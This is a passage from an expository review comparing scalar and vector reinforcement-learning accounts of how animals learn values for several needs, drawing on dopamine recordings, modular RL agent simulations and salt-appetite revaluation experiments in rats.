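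A cell's firing can also rise with value but do so more steeply for one type of reward than another, for example for juice than for food. Millidge and colleagues looked for this in 19 of the cells from the food and juice experiment. Firing rose with value in all 19, but in 7 of them the slope differed significantly between food and juice. Chance would produce about one such cell, and in 1,000 analyses with the reward labels shuffled, the count never reached 7.

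They also compared each cell's responses to the monkey's two favourite rewards, 0.9 ml of juice and 1.5 g of food. If the cells all carry one error signal and differ only in how strongly they respond, a cell that responds strongly to one cue should also respond strongly to the other. The correlation was slightly negative and close to zero.

One cell even fired below its resting rate when the monkey saw the cue for 1.5 g of food, its second favourite of the five rewards. This is hard to explain as an error in overall value, but easy to explain as an error in juice. If the five cues are equally common, the monkey can expect (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9)/5 = 0.32 ml of juice on an average trial. The food cue means no juice is coming, so the juice error is −0.32 ml, even though the cue is good news overall.

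Few of the cells were this selective, and most responded to both rewards in varying proportions. This counts against the simplest version of Reward Bases, which has one group of dopamine cells for each type of reward. But mixed cells can still carry separate errors if they mix them in different proportions. Suppose cell A responds with 2δ_f + δ_w and cell B with δ_f + 2δ_w. If A's response is 4 and B's is 5, the food error must be 1 and the water error 2. If both cells mixed the errors in the same proportions, we could recover only a weighted sum of them. Millidge and colleagues simulated a network with random mixtures, and it learned the correct separate values for juice and banana.

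### Varied cells with a single value

However, selective dopamine cells don't necessarily imply separate values. Millidge and colleagues contrast their model with a feature-specific error model, in which each dopamine cell receives information about only some features of the situation and computes its own share of the prediction error. The shares add up to one ordinary error, which trains one value function.

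Suppose there are two such cells, one for the light and one for the tone. When a light worth 3 comes on, the light's cell responds with 3 and the tone's cell with 0, and the total of 3 is the ordinary prediction error. When an unexpected reward worth 4 arrives, each cell responds with 2. The cells respond differently to cues but equally to unexpected rewards. If the brain kept separate errors for food and water, the cells should respond differently to the rewards too.

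The reanalysis covered only responses to cues, so it can't distinguish between these two explanations. Millidge and colleagues checked whether the cells just preferred certain pictures, and found that value and reward type together described the firing more simply than picture preference did. But a cell might receive input about a more general feature, such as "food is coming", and still contribute to a single error.

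Dopamine also responds to surprises that have little to do with value. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, found that dopamine cells in rats fired more when a reward contained extra drops and when only its flavour changed. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another. Release followed errors in these predictions, though neither cue had value for the rats at the time.

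These results are hard to reconcile with a dopamine signal that carries only value, but they also weaken the case for separate food and water values. A cell that prefers juice might be responding to an unexpected taste or texture. To show that the cell signals an error in the value of drink, an experimenter would have to change the animal's thirst as well as its reward.

### Changing the need

Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, tested mice with two tones. One signaled that a mouse could get a food pellet by poking its nose into one port, and the other signaled that water was available at a second port. After a night without food or a night without water, the mice heard both tones in random order. Hungry mice completed 68% of the food trials and 29% of the water trials, while thirsty mice completed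 more water trials than food trials.

The researchers recorded from individual dopamine cells using a fluorescent marker of calcium, which rises when a cell is active. In hungry mice, 72% of 84 cells responded to both tones, as did 62% of 69 cells in thirsty mice. Cells that responded more strongly to the food tone also tended to respond more strongly to the water tone, with correlations of about 0.55 and 0.5.

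This sample is larger than the 19 monkey cells, and it suggests the opposite. It is good evidence against separate groups of dopamine cells for food cues and water cues, but weaker evidence against varied mixtures of the two, since a correlation of 0.55 leaves 70% of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation is probably noise, but some could be real differences in how strongly cells respond to food cues relative to water cues. The correlation could also be partly an artefact if some cells gave a clearer signal than others. It would help to know whether a cell that responds more to food cues when the animal is hungry still does so on a day when the animal is thirsty, but the team couldn't reliably find the same cells again.

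Although the cells were shared, the effect of hunger was specific to food. In hungry mice, the average response to the food tone was about three times the response to the water tone. The team also produced "virtual hunger" in well-fed mice by activating AgRP neurons, the cells in the hypothalamus that promote hunger. This raised the average response to the food tone from 2.4 to 6.05 (in units of the signal's normal variation) but did not significantly change the response to the water tone.

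A single prediction error would behave this way if the animal's state included hunger, because a food cue is worth more to a hungry animal. The basic version of Reward Bases doesn't predict the result, since its errors are in units of food and water and don't depend on need, but a version that multiplies each error by the need weight does. So the result shows that need affects the error, but not whether there is one error or several. Mamaligas and colleagues also infer that hunger probably acts before the signal reaches the dopamine cells, because if hunger made the cells themselves more excitable, their responses to both tones should have strengthened.

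The evidence from insects is similarly mixed. Millidge and colleagues see a close match to separate errors in the fruit fly, where studies have linked particular dopamine cells to sugar, water, courtship or unpleasant stimuli. But *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences* reports three types of dopamine cell that responded to both water and sugar solution, whether the flies were hungry, thirsty or neither. Hunger strengthened the response to sugar in all three types, but not to plain water. Thirst strengthened the response to water in only one type. It also strengthened the response to sugar solution in two types, but not if the flies had drunk water first, presumably because a thirsty fly wants the solution partly for its water.

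### Food and water inside the body

The best evidence for separate signals comes from dopamine activity after an animal has swallowed. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, let thirsty mice drink for five minutes while recording from their dopamine cells. About 22% of the cells became active as the mice licked. About ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was no longer there, a second wave of activity began in 39% of the cells.

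This second wave tracked water entering the blood. It appeared when the researchers pumped plain water directly into the stomach, but not when the mice drank salt water that would dehydrate them. Liquid food pumped into the stomach activated 10% of the cells during the infusion and 13% afterwards. When the team compared the same cells across experiments, a cell's response to water in the body did not predict its response to nutrients.

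We would not expect this from either a single broadcast error or a feature-specific model with a shared reward, because the cells responded to the outcomes themselves. The signals also matter for learning. Mice learned to prefer one of two fluids purely because it rehydrated them better, but not when the researchers silenced their dopamine cells after each drink.

Different parts of the brain also received different signals. Nutrients in the gut raised dopamine at only one of the seven sites the team measured, the basolateral amygdala. Water in the gut raised it at several sites, but not in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that features heavily in theories of reward learning. This is fairly direct evidence against the claim that every part of the brain that learns receives the same number.

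This doesn't settle the matter, because the responses last for tens of minutes and may reflect the state of the body more than an error in prediction. A later stage could still combine them into one value. Mamaligas and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, suggest that dopamine cells may follow one principle for cues from outside the body and another for signals from inside it. An animal could then have separate signals for the effects of food and water on its body, and a largely shared signal for the sights and sounds that predict them.

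Grove and colleagues also found that activating the brain's thirst neurons had little effect on dopamine cells by itself, but amplified their response when water arrived. Activating hunger neurons did the same for nutrients. We would expect this if the brain multiplies the amount of each outcome by the current need for it. Both the scalar and the vector account include this product.

A 1994 experiment by Conover, Woodside and Shizgal suggests that this weighting happens before different rewards are added. Rats chose between a salt solution and electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which rats will work hard to obtain. The two rewards could compete, but they could also add up, so that the two together were worth more than stimulation alone. Depriving the rats of sodium increased the value of the salt but not of the stimulation.

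The addition is evidence against a strict contest in which only the strongest influence matters. The effect of sodium shows that the need doesn't simply amplify a total the brain has already computed, since that would have made the stimulation more valuable too. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the brain applies the weight when it computes a reward or when it makes a choice, because the weight comes before the sum in both cases. Artificial stimulation also bypasses the senses, so it may join the natural signals at an unusual point.

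Most tasks in this field are also limited because a cue leads straight to a reward. Mahajan and Seymour point out that all the competing learning rules then reduce to the same simple one. The rules differ when the animal has to take several steps and its priorities keep changing. Suppose a monkey spends a week pursuing one juice. Its stored value for the other juice should deteriorate if it learns every value from its current behaviour, but stay accurate if it learns each value as Mahajan and Seymour propose.

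### A common currency in the frontal cortex

Even if the brain learns about each need separately, it may add up the results before it acts. In a 2012 review, Levy and Glimcher pooled 13 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, follows the subjective value of different kinds of reward. They proposed that this region represents value in a common currency, which would let people compare different rewards, such as a snack and a sum of money.

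Vamplew and colleagues accept that something like a common currency may exist there, but they think its changing exchange rate limits any account based on a single objective. The region responds more to food when a person is hungry and more to drink when they are thirsty. It's not clear why this should limit such an account, since a scalar reward that depends on internal state also has a changing exchange rate, which is why our rat switches from pellets to water as it eats. A fixed exchange rate would be much harder for the scalar account to explain.

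A common currency fits the vector account equally well, since that account also produces one number, a weighted sum, at the time of choice. Brain imaging reveals little about how the brain arrives at that number, because each point in a scan averages over very many neurons. If neurons that respond to food lay beside neurons that respond to water, they would look like a single region that responds to both.

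Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain computes economic values, in the frontal cortex or anywhere else. An animal can learn directly which action to take in each situation, or compare options one feature at a time, without giving each option an overall value. Brain activity that appears to represent value may instead reflect attention or preparation for movement, since a valuable option prompts both. If they are right, the needs may interact only through competition between actions.

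Consistent choices can't show whether the brain adds needs together. Lak and colleagues say only that their monkeys chose "as if" they used a common scale. A strict contest between needs would also produce consistent rankings, because we can score each option by its strongest push, and numbers always have a consistent order. A better test is the rat's choice between a pellet and a piece of fruit that is less filling but also quenches thirst. If the rat prefers the fruit, and frontal neurons respond more to the fruit than to its food or water alone, some part of the brain is probably adding the two needs together. To answer Hayden and Niv, the experimenters would also have to show that the fruit wasn't just attracting more attention.

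## What each representation costs to learn

Two agents that eventually make the same choices may need very different amounts of experience to learn them. An animal has to eat while it learns, so a representation that takes too long to learn may be useless to it, even if it is equivalent to a faster one in the long run.

### Counting the stored values

Suppose an agent has three needs, each at one of ten levels, in the simulated room where Millidge and colleagues tested their model, which has 36 squares and three types of object. The needs can combine in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways. If the agent treats its needs as part of the state, it has 36 × 1,000 = 36,000 situations to evaluate. If it keeps one value per square for each type of outcome, it has 36 × 3 = 108 values to learn. A fourth need would multiply the 36,000 situations by ten but add only 36 values to the 108.

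An agent that wanders evenly around the room for 1,000 steps visits each square about 28 times. In that time it can meet at most 1,000 of the 36,000 combinations of square and needs, or less than 3%.

Millidge and colleagues object to the augmented state partly on these grounds. An agent that adds hunger to its inputs has to learn from experience how hunger affects the value of food, whereas Reward Bases has the rule built in. The agent with the augmented state also has to learn in a much larger space of situations, and if needs vary continuously, it might have to learn its values almost from scratch at every new level of need. Millidge and colleagues argue for these points but don't simulate them. The TD agent that adapts slowly in their simulations can't observe its internal state at all.

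The setups behind the 36,000 and 108 figures also differ both in whether the agent splits its values by need and in whether those values depend on its current needs.

| | Needs left out of the stored values | Needs included |
|---|---|---|
| One overall value | 36 | 36,000 |
| One value for each need | 108 | 108,000 |

The agent with 36 values has to relearn them whenever its needs change, like the simulated mouse that couldn't observe its own sodium level. Splitting the values by need triples the size of the table in either column, so the table is smaller only because it leaves the needs out. But values that leave out the needs were wrong for the path to the fork and the meal that changed the weights.

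The successor representation is an option in between. It stores how often the agent can expect to be in each square from each possible starting square, which takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers. The agent can use these numbers to compute values for any rewards on the squares, including types it didn't know about while learning. In the simulated room, the successor representation performed about as well as Reward Bases.

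Each need can instead have its own module that tracks only the agent's square and that need, for 3 × 360 = 1,080 values. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, point out that this also saves computation. Value iteration, a standard planning method, repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of the states that might follow it, so the work can grow with the square of the number of states. With 36,000 states, there are about 1.3 billion pairs of states to check for each action, compared with about 390,000 in total for three modules of 360 states. Most squares aren't neighbours, though, so a sensible planner would skip nearly all the pairs in both cases. The modules don't account for how the other needs will affect the agent's later choices, and Zhang and colleagues present the method as an approximation. With modules for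 following a path, avoiding obstacles and collecting targets, the method accurately predicted how people walked through a virtual room.

### One learner or four

Splitting the reward might still help an agent that keeps all its needs in the state. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated agents that had four needs.

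Each agent moved on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner of a square. It could see nearby resources and its own four internal levels. These levels started at 0.5, had set points of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step. Standing near one resource raised the matching level while the other three usually kept falling. The agent had a single run of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

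The single learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values. Its reward was the fall in total drive. The modular agent had four smaller networks, one for each need. Each network received the same inputs as the single learner, including all four internal levels, but its reward came only from its own need. For each action, the agent added up the four networks' values, and it took the action with the highest total. Each agent had about 1.09 million parameters.

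The single learner came close to every set point the team tried, but it did better with a long initial period of random exploration. The modular agent's performance hardly changed when the team varied this period from one step to 10,000. Even with almost no random actions, it did as well as the best single learners or better. The modular agent also stabilised its internal levels sooner.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's behavior provides exploration for the others. When food is the most pressing need, the food network's values direct the agent to the food, and the water network learns about that part of the grid from the same trip. Later, the water network directs the agent and the food network learns from that trip. The modules can therefore learn about new parts of the grid without any of them having to act at random.

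The modular agent used Q-learning in each network, so it could suffer from the illusion of control, in which each network's values are calculated as if that network will make all the later choices. A low discount factor probably limited the effect. The agent used a γ of 0.5, the value at which the single learner did best, and the rat in the earlier example waits forever only when γ is above 0.6.

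In another test, the team fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through training, far above any value the networks had been trained on. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

This second result may have more to do with the reward than with the number of learners. The single learner's total drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of its needs. Normally, correcting a deviation of 1 when all the other levels are at their set points earns a reward of 1. With one level stuck 15 units too high, the same correction earns only

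√(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002.

This is an extreme case of the interaction between needs, in which one huge need leaves almost no reward for relieving the others. In the modular agent, the drive for each need was its square, so the correction still earned 1. A single learner rewarded for reducing the *sum* of the squares would also have earned 226 − 225 = 1. The two agents therefore differed in their rewards as well as their architecture, and a fairer test would reward the single learner for reducing that sum.

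A longer study followed, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). In various simulated environments, modular agents again explored without being given a rule for exploring. They also coped better when the environment changed and still maintained their internal levels well as the number of conflicting needs increased. The study attributes both advantages to this built-in exploration and to a more efficient representation.

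In their later review (2025), Yoshida and colleagues agree that having several needs makes exploration harder, but not that the solution has to be modular. They note that an agent that has found water must keep returning to it while searching for food. They suggest adapting model-based exploration methods or adding a reward for novelty, either of which a single learner could use.

### Needs that change from day to day

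Theoretical work gives a more general estimate of how much harder learning becomes when needs change. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, study an agent whose weights on several rewards may change at the start of every episode, which we can think of as a day, in whatever way is hardest for the agent. The agent knows its weights for the day and the rewards for each action in each state, but it has to learn where its actions lead. Its regret is how much less total reward it has collected so far than an agent that followed the best policy for each day's weights.

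The regret of Wu and colleagues' algorithm grows with the square root of the number of days, so the average loss per day shrinks towards zero. Regret also grows with the square root of the number of needs, until there are as many needs as states. An agent with three needs therefore takes about three times as many days as an agent with one to reach the same average daily loss. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

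The number of days also grows in proportion to the number of states. If our agent treated its 36,000 combinations of square and needs as unrelated states, the same kind of bound would give about 1,000 times as many days as for the squares alone, instead of three times as many. The 1,000-fold estimate is very pessimistic, because hunger doesn't change the layout of the room, and an agent that knew this would have much less to learn.

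They also consider an agent that explores with no preferences at all and must later do well under any weights. The exploration required grows with the number of needs times the number of states, which is 3 × 36 = 108 in our room. If the agent had to prepare for every possible reward function, the exploration would grow with the square of the number of states, which is 1,296. Reward Bases and the successor representation store 108 and 1,296 numbers respectively, for a similar reason, since an agent has less to learn when it knows in advance which few things it might want.

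However, the algorithm learns a map of its surroundings and plans a new policy for each day's weights, so the bound is not evidence that an agent can efficiently store separate values. The weights also come from outside and stay fixed all day, whereas an animal changes its own by eating. On the other hand, no adversary sets an animal's hunger, and Wu and colleagues say that learning is no harder than with a single objective if the weights are fixed or come from a fixed distribution.

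### Generalising across levels of hunger

A defender of the scalar account can reply that 36,000 is the cost of a *table*, which the account doesn't require. Consider a learner that estimates a single value from its surroundings and its need weights, using the formula

V(x, m) = m_f V_f(x) + m_w V_w(x).

This is both one scalar value over an augmented state and the vector account's weighted sum. In our room with three needs, it has the same 108 adjustable numbers as Reward Bases, and it generalises to every level of hunger and thirst.

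The two learners may still differ in speed, because Reward Bases observes food and water separately while an ordinary scalar learner observes only the total reward. Suppose the rat's weights are 3 for food and 2 for water every time it gets a pellet with one unit of food, so the reward is always 3. A scalar learner that starts from zero and corrects each component in proportion to its weight learns a food value of 0.69 and a water value of 0.46. The total is right (3 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.46 ≈ 3), but the learner has wrongly attributed part of the reward to water. If the rat then drinks until its water weight is zero, the learner values the pellet at about 2.1 instead of 3.

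Varied experience corrects this. If the rat also gets pellets when its food weight is 1 and its water weight is 2, the reward is 1, and only a food value of 1 and a water value of 0 fit both cases. Reward Bases can learn these values without the variety. So even when both learners store the same 108 numbers, what they can observe affects how quickly they learn the correct ones.

A learner with the full augmented state can use the same information. Yoshida and colleagues describe agents that know how their internal state works but not how their surroundings work, much as people can predict when they will be hungry. Such an agent could sense that a pellet contains 1 unit of food and work out what the pellet would have been worth at every other combination of needs. It could then update all 1,000 entries for a square after one visit. This takes more computation but no more experience, and it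 largely answers the objection that the agent must discover for itself how need affects value.

Neural networks can also generalise without a formula chosen in advance. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged animal to reach two kinds of food by controlling its own joints. Its network received 27 numbers about its body's position and movement, 40 about nearby food, and 2 for its nutrient levels. A table with ten levels for each of these 69 inputs would need 10⁶⁹ entries. The two needs were a small part of the problem, and the network would have had to generalise even without them.

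The reward was a single number, the fall in squared distance from the set point minus small penalties for posture and effort. The simulated animals learned to forage and reproduced three patterns found in real animals on unbalanced diets. Some animals get as close as they can to their ideal intake overall. Others overeat one nutrient by as much as they undereat the other, and still others regulate one nutrient and ignore the second. Yoshida and colleagues obtained all three patterns with the same reward function by changing only how the simulated body processed nutrients.

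The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* also use one network with a single value output. In the simplest experiment, an agent can eat food or pass it to a partner, and each has either high or low energy. When the agent's total drive includes half of its partner's, the partner's hunger is in effect a second need. Agents that could observe this need learned to pass food selectively, when the partner's energy was low. Agents with the same reward that couldn't observe it passed food often and oversupplied the partner. With only four combinations of energy levels, even a table would have been easy to learn.

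These experiments show that agents can learn the augmented form, but not that they learn it as fast as the modular form. The four-legged agents trained in parallel simulations, which no animal can do. Both studies varied the body or the reward rather than the number of learners, so they aren't evidence against the modular agents' advantage in exploration.

### Learning while hungry or full

The agents described so far learn about food whether or not they are hungry. Millidge and colleagues consider this ideal if learning uses no resources, because it prepares the animal for any future need. Real animals may not learn this way, however. One sign is that the fish described earlier preferred a stimulus they had first met while hungry.

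Cone and colleagues found a similar effect in dopamine responses. Millidge and colleagues describe the experiment as being about hunger and food, but van Swieten and Bogacz, who replot its data, say it used sodium depletion and rewarded the animals with an infusion of salt. Animals that were either depleted of sodium or in balance learned that a cue predicted the salt, and the experimenters then tested them in one state or the other.

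To explain these results, van Swieten and Bogacz proposed the need-scaled prediction error described earlier, which is m(r − V) when the salt arrives. With the same need weights (0.2 and 2) and learning rate as before, and a salt reward of size 0.5, the responses after 50 training trials are:

| State in training | State in test | Observed response | Model's response to cue | Model's response to salt |
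|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | Neither | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Balanced | Depleted | Salt | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Depleted | Balanced | Neither | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Depleted | Depleted | Cue | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the cue had reliably predicted the salt, but the animals responded to the salt as if they had never learned about it. In the model, this happens because learning is very slow in the balanced state. The rule squares the need weight, so an animal learns when it has a surplus as well as when it has a deficit, but learns nothing when it is exactly at its set point.

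Millidge and colleagues use this rule in one version of Reward Bases. They suggest that the rule makes an animal learn fastest when learning is most urgent, and saves the energy of changing its synapses when it isn't.

The rule also follows from a scalar account when the animal has a single need. Suppose the animal estimates one scalar value, mV, on the augmented state. Its error is mr − mV, which is m(r − V). To reduce the squared error, it should change V in proportion to m times that error, which brings in the second factor of m. Van Swieten and Bogacz derive the rule this way. The vector account adds something only when there are several needs, because each then has its own error. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a homeostatic model, built on a traditional reinforcement learning agent, in which responses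 likewise depend on both the taste of sodium and the need for it.

Even a plain augmented table fits all four rows. If "cue while balanced" and "cue while depleted" are separate entries, training in one state leaves the other entry blank. A depleted animal that trained while balanced has no value for the cue, so the salt is completely unexpected. A balanced animal has little reason to respond to salt. The animals in this experiment seemed to show the same failure to generalise that makes the table an inefficient learner.

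Longer training could distinguish between the two explanations. After 1,000 trials in the nearly balanced state, an animal using the need-scaled rule would have learned 98% of the salt's value, so the cue should produce a strong response as soon as the animal is depleted. With the table, the entry for "cue while depleted" would still be blank, so the cue should produce no response however long the training.

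## Revaluing an outcome at once when a need appears

If an animal has no stored value for a cue in the salt-depleted state, the cue should be uninformative the first time the animal runs short of salt. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested 12 rats in this situation in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*.

### The salt lever

During training, a metal lever slid out of one wall with a distinctive sound, and then a squirt of 9% sodium chloride solution, about three times as salty as seawater, ran into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The salt made the rats gape in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by a squirt of 17% sucrose, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats received the squirts whatever they did. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sucrose lever but turned away from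 the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

One night, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of sodium deficiency. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never had a salt appetite. The next day the rats saw the levers again, at first without any squirts.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the sucrose lever did not change significantly, and they still ignored the third lever.

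Later that day the squirts resumed, and the rats now showed signs of enjoying the salt. Tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive, so the lever's appeal had already changed fully before the squirts resumed. After the rats' sodium levels recovered, the lever lost much of its appeal, even though they had not tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test.

In 21 other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after they have been active. In part of the nucleus accumbens, Fos was 1,700% above normal in depleted rats that saw the salt lever, and much less elevated in depleted rats that did not see it. With only 21 rats in four groups, these estimates are rough, but they suggest that the response required both the need and the cue.

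Because salt was the only unpleasant outcome, the experiment can't distinguish a rat that revalues only salt when short of sodium from one that reverses every bad value. The second rule is unlikely, but a fourth lever followed by something bitter would have excluded it.

### Why a cached value gives no guidance

Suppose a rat stores one overall value for each combination of cue and sodium level. Training at normal sodium gives the salt lever a value of, say, −0.9, but leaves the entry for "salt lever while depleted" at its starting value. If that starting value is 0, the rat should ignore the lever when depleted. If the rat instead uses the value from the nearest sodium level it has experienced, it should avoid the lever. The real rats neither ignored nor avoided it.

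Dayan and Berridge (2014) make the general point in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that model-free learning provides no information about how a stored value should change when the motivational state changes. Millidge and colleagues use the same argument against adding needs to the state, but they say only that a model-free learner with needs in its state is not guaranteed to respond correctly at once.

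They are right to be cautious. Suppose m, the need weight for salt, is −1 throughout training. Then V = −0.9 and V = 0.9m both fit every training trial perfectly, so the rat can't tell from experience which is correct. If depletion raises m to 2, the first formula gives −0.9 and the second gives 1.8. A learner built to use the second formula would pass the test, even though it caches a single value. The objection therefore applies to learners that must learn from experience how sodium affects value.

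Evolution could have given rats a liking for salt when they are depleted of it, but not a liking for one particular metal lever. So the rat must have kept from training some link between the lever and salt, not just a record that the lever was bad.

### How Reward Bases makes the switch

Reward Bases stores how much salt the lever brings, regardless of how pleasant the salt is. If the squirt contains 1 unit of salt and comes one step after the lever, the lever's salt value approaches 0.9 (with γ = 0.9), even though the rat hates every squirt. With a weight of −1 on salt, the salt lever is worth −0.9. When the weight rises to 2, the lever is worth 1.8 before the rat has tasted any more salt. The sucrose lever has a salt value of zero, so its worth stays the same.

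Much of this has to be in place before the rat is ever short of salt. The rat needs a sensor that measures how much salt it is getting, whether or not it wants any, and a separate value for salt that it keeps updating even while salt is useless to it. It also needs a weight with the right sign at a sodium level it has never experienced. Millidge and colleagues assume the sensor and the separate value. For the weight, they suggest that the brain subtracts the current sodium level from the set point, perhaps through innate wiring in the hypothalamus.

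That rule sets the weight to zero for a rat exactly at its set point, so the rat should be indifferent to the salt lever, but the trained rats recoiled from it. The model therefore fits the result only if they already had more sodium than they needed. The drive-reduction reward doesn't require this assumption. If the squirt adds 2 units of sodium to a rat at its set point, the squared need rises from 0 to 4, and the reward is −4.

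Recordings of dopamine cells support a change in the sign of salt's value. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the cells' activity fell below its resting level when rats tasted salt under normal conditions. After sodium depletion, salt produced larger peaks in activity than sucrose did.

The results from Cone and colleagues are harder to explain. Their rats learned about a salt cue while their salt levels were normal and showed no dopamine response to it once they were salt-depleted, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats responded to their cue as soon as they were depleted.

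The need-scaled learning rule of van Swieten and Bogacz might explain the difference. Under that rule, a nearly balanced rat, which hardly cares about the salt, learns only 18% of its value in 50 trials, while a rat that finds the salt disgusting, with a weight of −1, learns 99% at the same basic learning rate. This is only a conjecture, and the experiments also measured different things, approach in one and dopamine in the other.

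### Three rival explanations

A planner can also make the switch, because it remembers that the lever leads to salt and works out what salt is worth now. Dayan and Berridge favour this explanation, but they note that the rats' only memories of strong salt were unpleasant, so a planner that looked up how good salt had been in the past would still avoid the lever. It has to combine a memory of what the lever brings with the present state of the body. Robinson and Berridge similarly propose that the rats relied on a memory of the salty taste, not of its value.

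Millidge and colleagues object that planning is complex and probably depends on the cortex, whereas even fruit flies adjust their behaviour to their needs. In a 1982 experiment by Wirsig and Grill, rats without a neocortex still revalued what they had learned when they developed a salt appetite. This is good evidence that revaluation doesn't require elaborate cortical planning. But a single learned link from a lever to a taste is a simple model, and it may not need a cortex.

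The successor representation, which stores how often each situation leads to each later one, gives the same answer. For the salt lever, the entry for "salt in the mouth" is 0.9, and multiplying it by salt's current worth of 2 gives 1.8. It has an advantage when a change has nothing to do with a need. If an experimenter makes one of two equally nourishing foods sickening, the successor representation can lower the worth of that food's cue alone, whereas a learner with only one value for food has to lower both cues or neither.

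The remaining proposal is that the need acts directly on the cue's appeal. It builds on work by the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates, which *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* summarises. Bindra suggested that a cue takes on some of the motivating properties of its reward, and Toates that its appeal also depends on the animal's internal state. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into a formula. For salt, it is

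appeal of cue = (r + log κ) + γV(next situation),

where r is the learned value of the reward that the cue directly predicts, and κ is a positive number that reflects the body's present state. If the body is as it was in training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0. If r is −1 and depletion raises log κ to 2, the immediate part becomes 1 and the lever attracts the rat. For most other needs, the model multiplies r by κ instead, but multiplying by a positive number can't turn repulsion into attraction.

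A negative κ could do this, but Zhang and colleagues reject it because it would reverse the order of preference. Suppose three levers deliver 1, 2 and 3 units of salt, and are worth −1, −2 and −3 during training. Changing a weight from −1 to 1 makes them worth 1, 2 and 3, so the worst lever becomes the best. Adding 4 to each value instead makes them worth 3, 2 and 1, so the lever that delivers the least salt remains the best. Zhang and colleagues consider preserving the order more realistic, since when a whole group of outcomes loses its value, an animal often still prefers its favourite to the others in the group.

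The same objection applies to Reward Bases, whose salt weight does change sign. With squared needs, the order of the levers' drive-reduction rewards depends on the size of the deficit. The three levers are worth 7, 12 and 15 to a rat 4 units short, but 3, 4 and 3 to a rat 2 units short. Training rats with three concentrations and then depleting the rats by different amounts would therefore test all these models.

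Berridge co-wrote both papers, and the later one acknowledges that the κ formula describes the change in appeal without explaining how the brain computes it. To change the salt lever's appeal without changing the sucrose lever's, the brain must know which outcome each lever predicts, and that knowledge is already part of a model.

### Experiments that could separate them

The explanations lead to different predictions if the salt is two steps away. Suppose a tone comes before the lever and the lever before the salt. The experimenter depletes one group of rats of salt and plays the tone alone. With a second group, the experimenter first presents the lever alone repeatedly until the rats ignore it, then depletes them and plays the tone.

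| Explanation | Tone, if the lever still means salt | Tone, if the lever now means nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One cached value that ignores sodium | Repels | Repels |
| Reward Bases | Attracts | Attracts |
| Successor representation | Attracts | Attracts |
| Planning | Attracts | No effect |
| Direct modulation by need | Repels | No effect |

A planner predicts that the tone leads to the lever, which now leads to nothing. Reward Bases and the successor representation store a separate prediction for the tone, which stays out of date until the rats hear the tone again. Under direct modulation, κ changes only the reward that comes next. If κ does not act on the tone because no salt directly follows it, the tone's appeal depends on the lever's old stored value, which is negative in the first group and zero in the second.

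Zhang and colleagues report an experiment similar to the first test, with two cues in a row followed by sucrose. They recorded from the ventral pallidum, which passes on signals from the brain's reward circuits. The cells normally responded most to the first cue. After the rats had received amphetamine, the cells responded more strongly to the second cue, starting with its first presentation, and less strongly to the first. This fits direct modulation, but amphetamine isn't a need and may not act as hunger or salt appetite does.

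Dayan and Berridge also cite older experiments in which revaluing an outcome had less effect on cues that animals had learned about only through another cue. These results are hard to explain with Reward Bases too, because it multiplies the values of near and distant cues by the same weight.

Animals are often slower to revalue actions than cues. In a 1952 experiment by Thistlethwaite, rats learned the way to water in a maze while thirsty. When they were later hungry, they kept going to the water rather than the food until they had eaten the food while hungry. In some salt experiments, rats likewise failed to work for salt until they had tasted it while short of it. If Reward Bases governed actions as well as responses to cues, the rats should have switched at once.

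A planner should also revalue an outcome at once when a need appears, but Dayan and Berridge describe a possible explanation, from Daw, Niv and Dayan, for why an animal may not. A planner's estimates may be less certain in an unfamiliar state, so habits control behavior until the animal tastes the outcome again. Cues might be easier to revalue because the animal doesn't also have to judge whether its action will work.

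### Dopamine on the first trial after a meal

Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) looked for immediate revaluation in dopamine release in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*. Eight hungry rats learned to press one lever for food pellets and another for sucrose solution. Before some sessions, the rats had free access to one of the two for an hour, and on average ate 11.5 g of pellets or drank about 25 ml of solution. The researchers then measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens.

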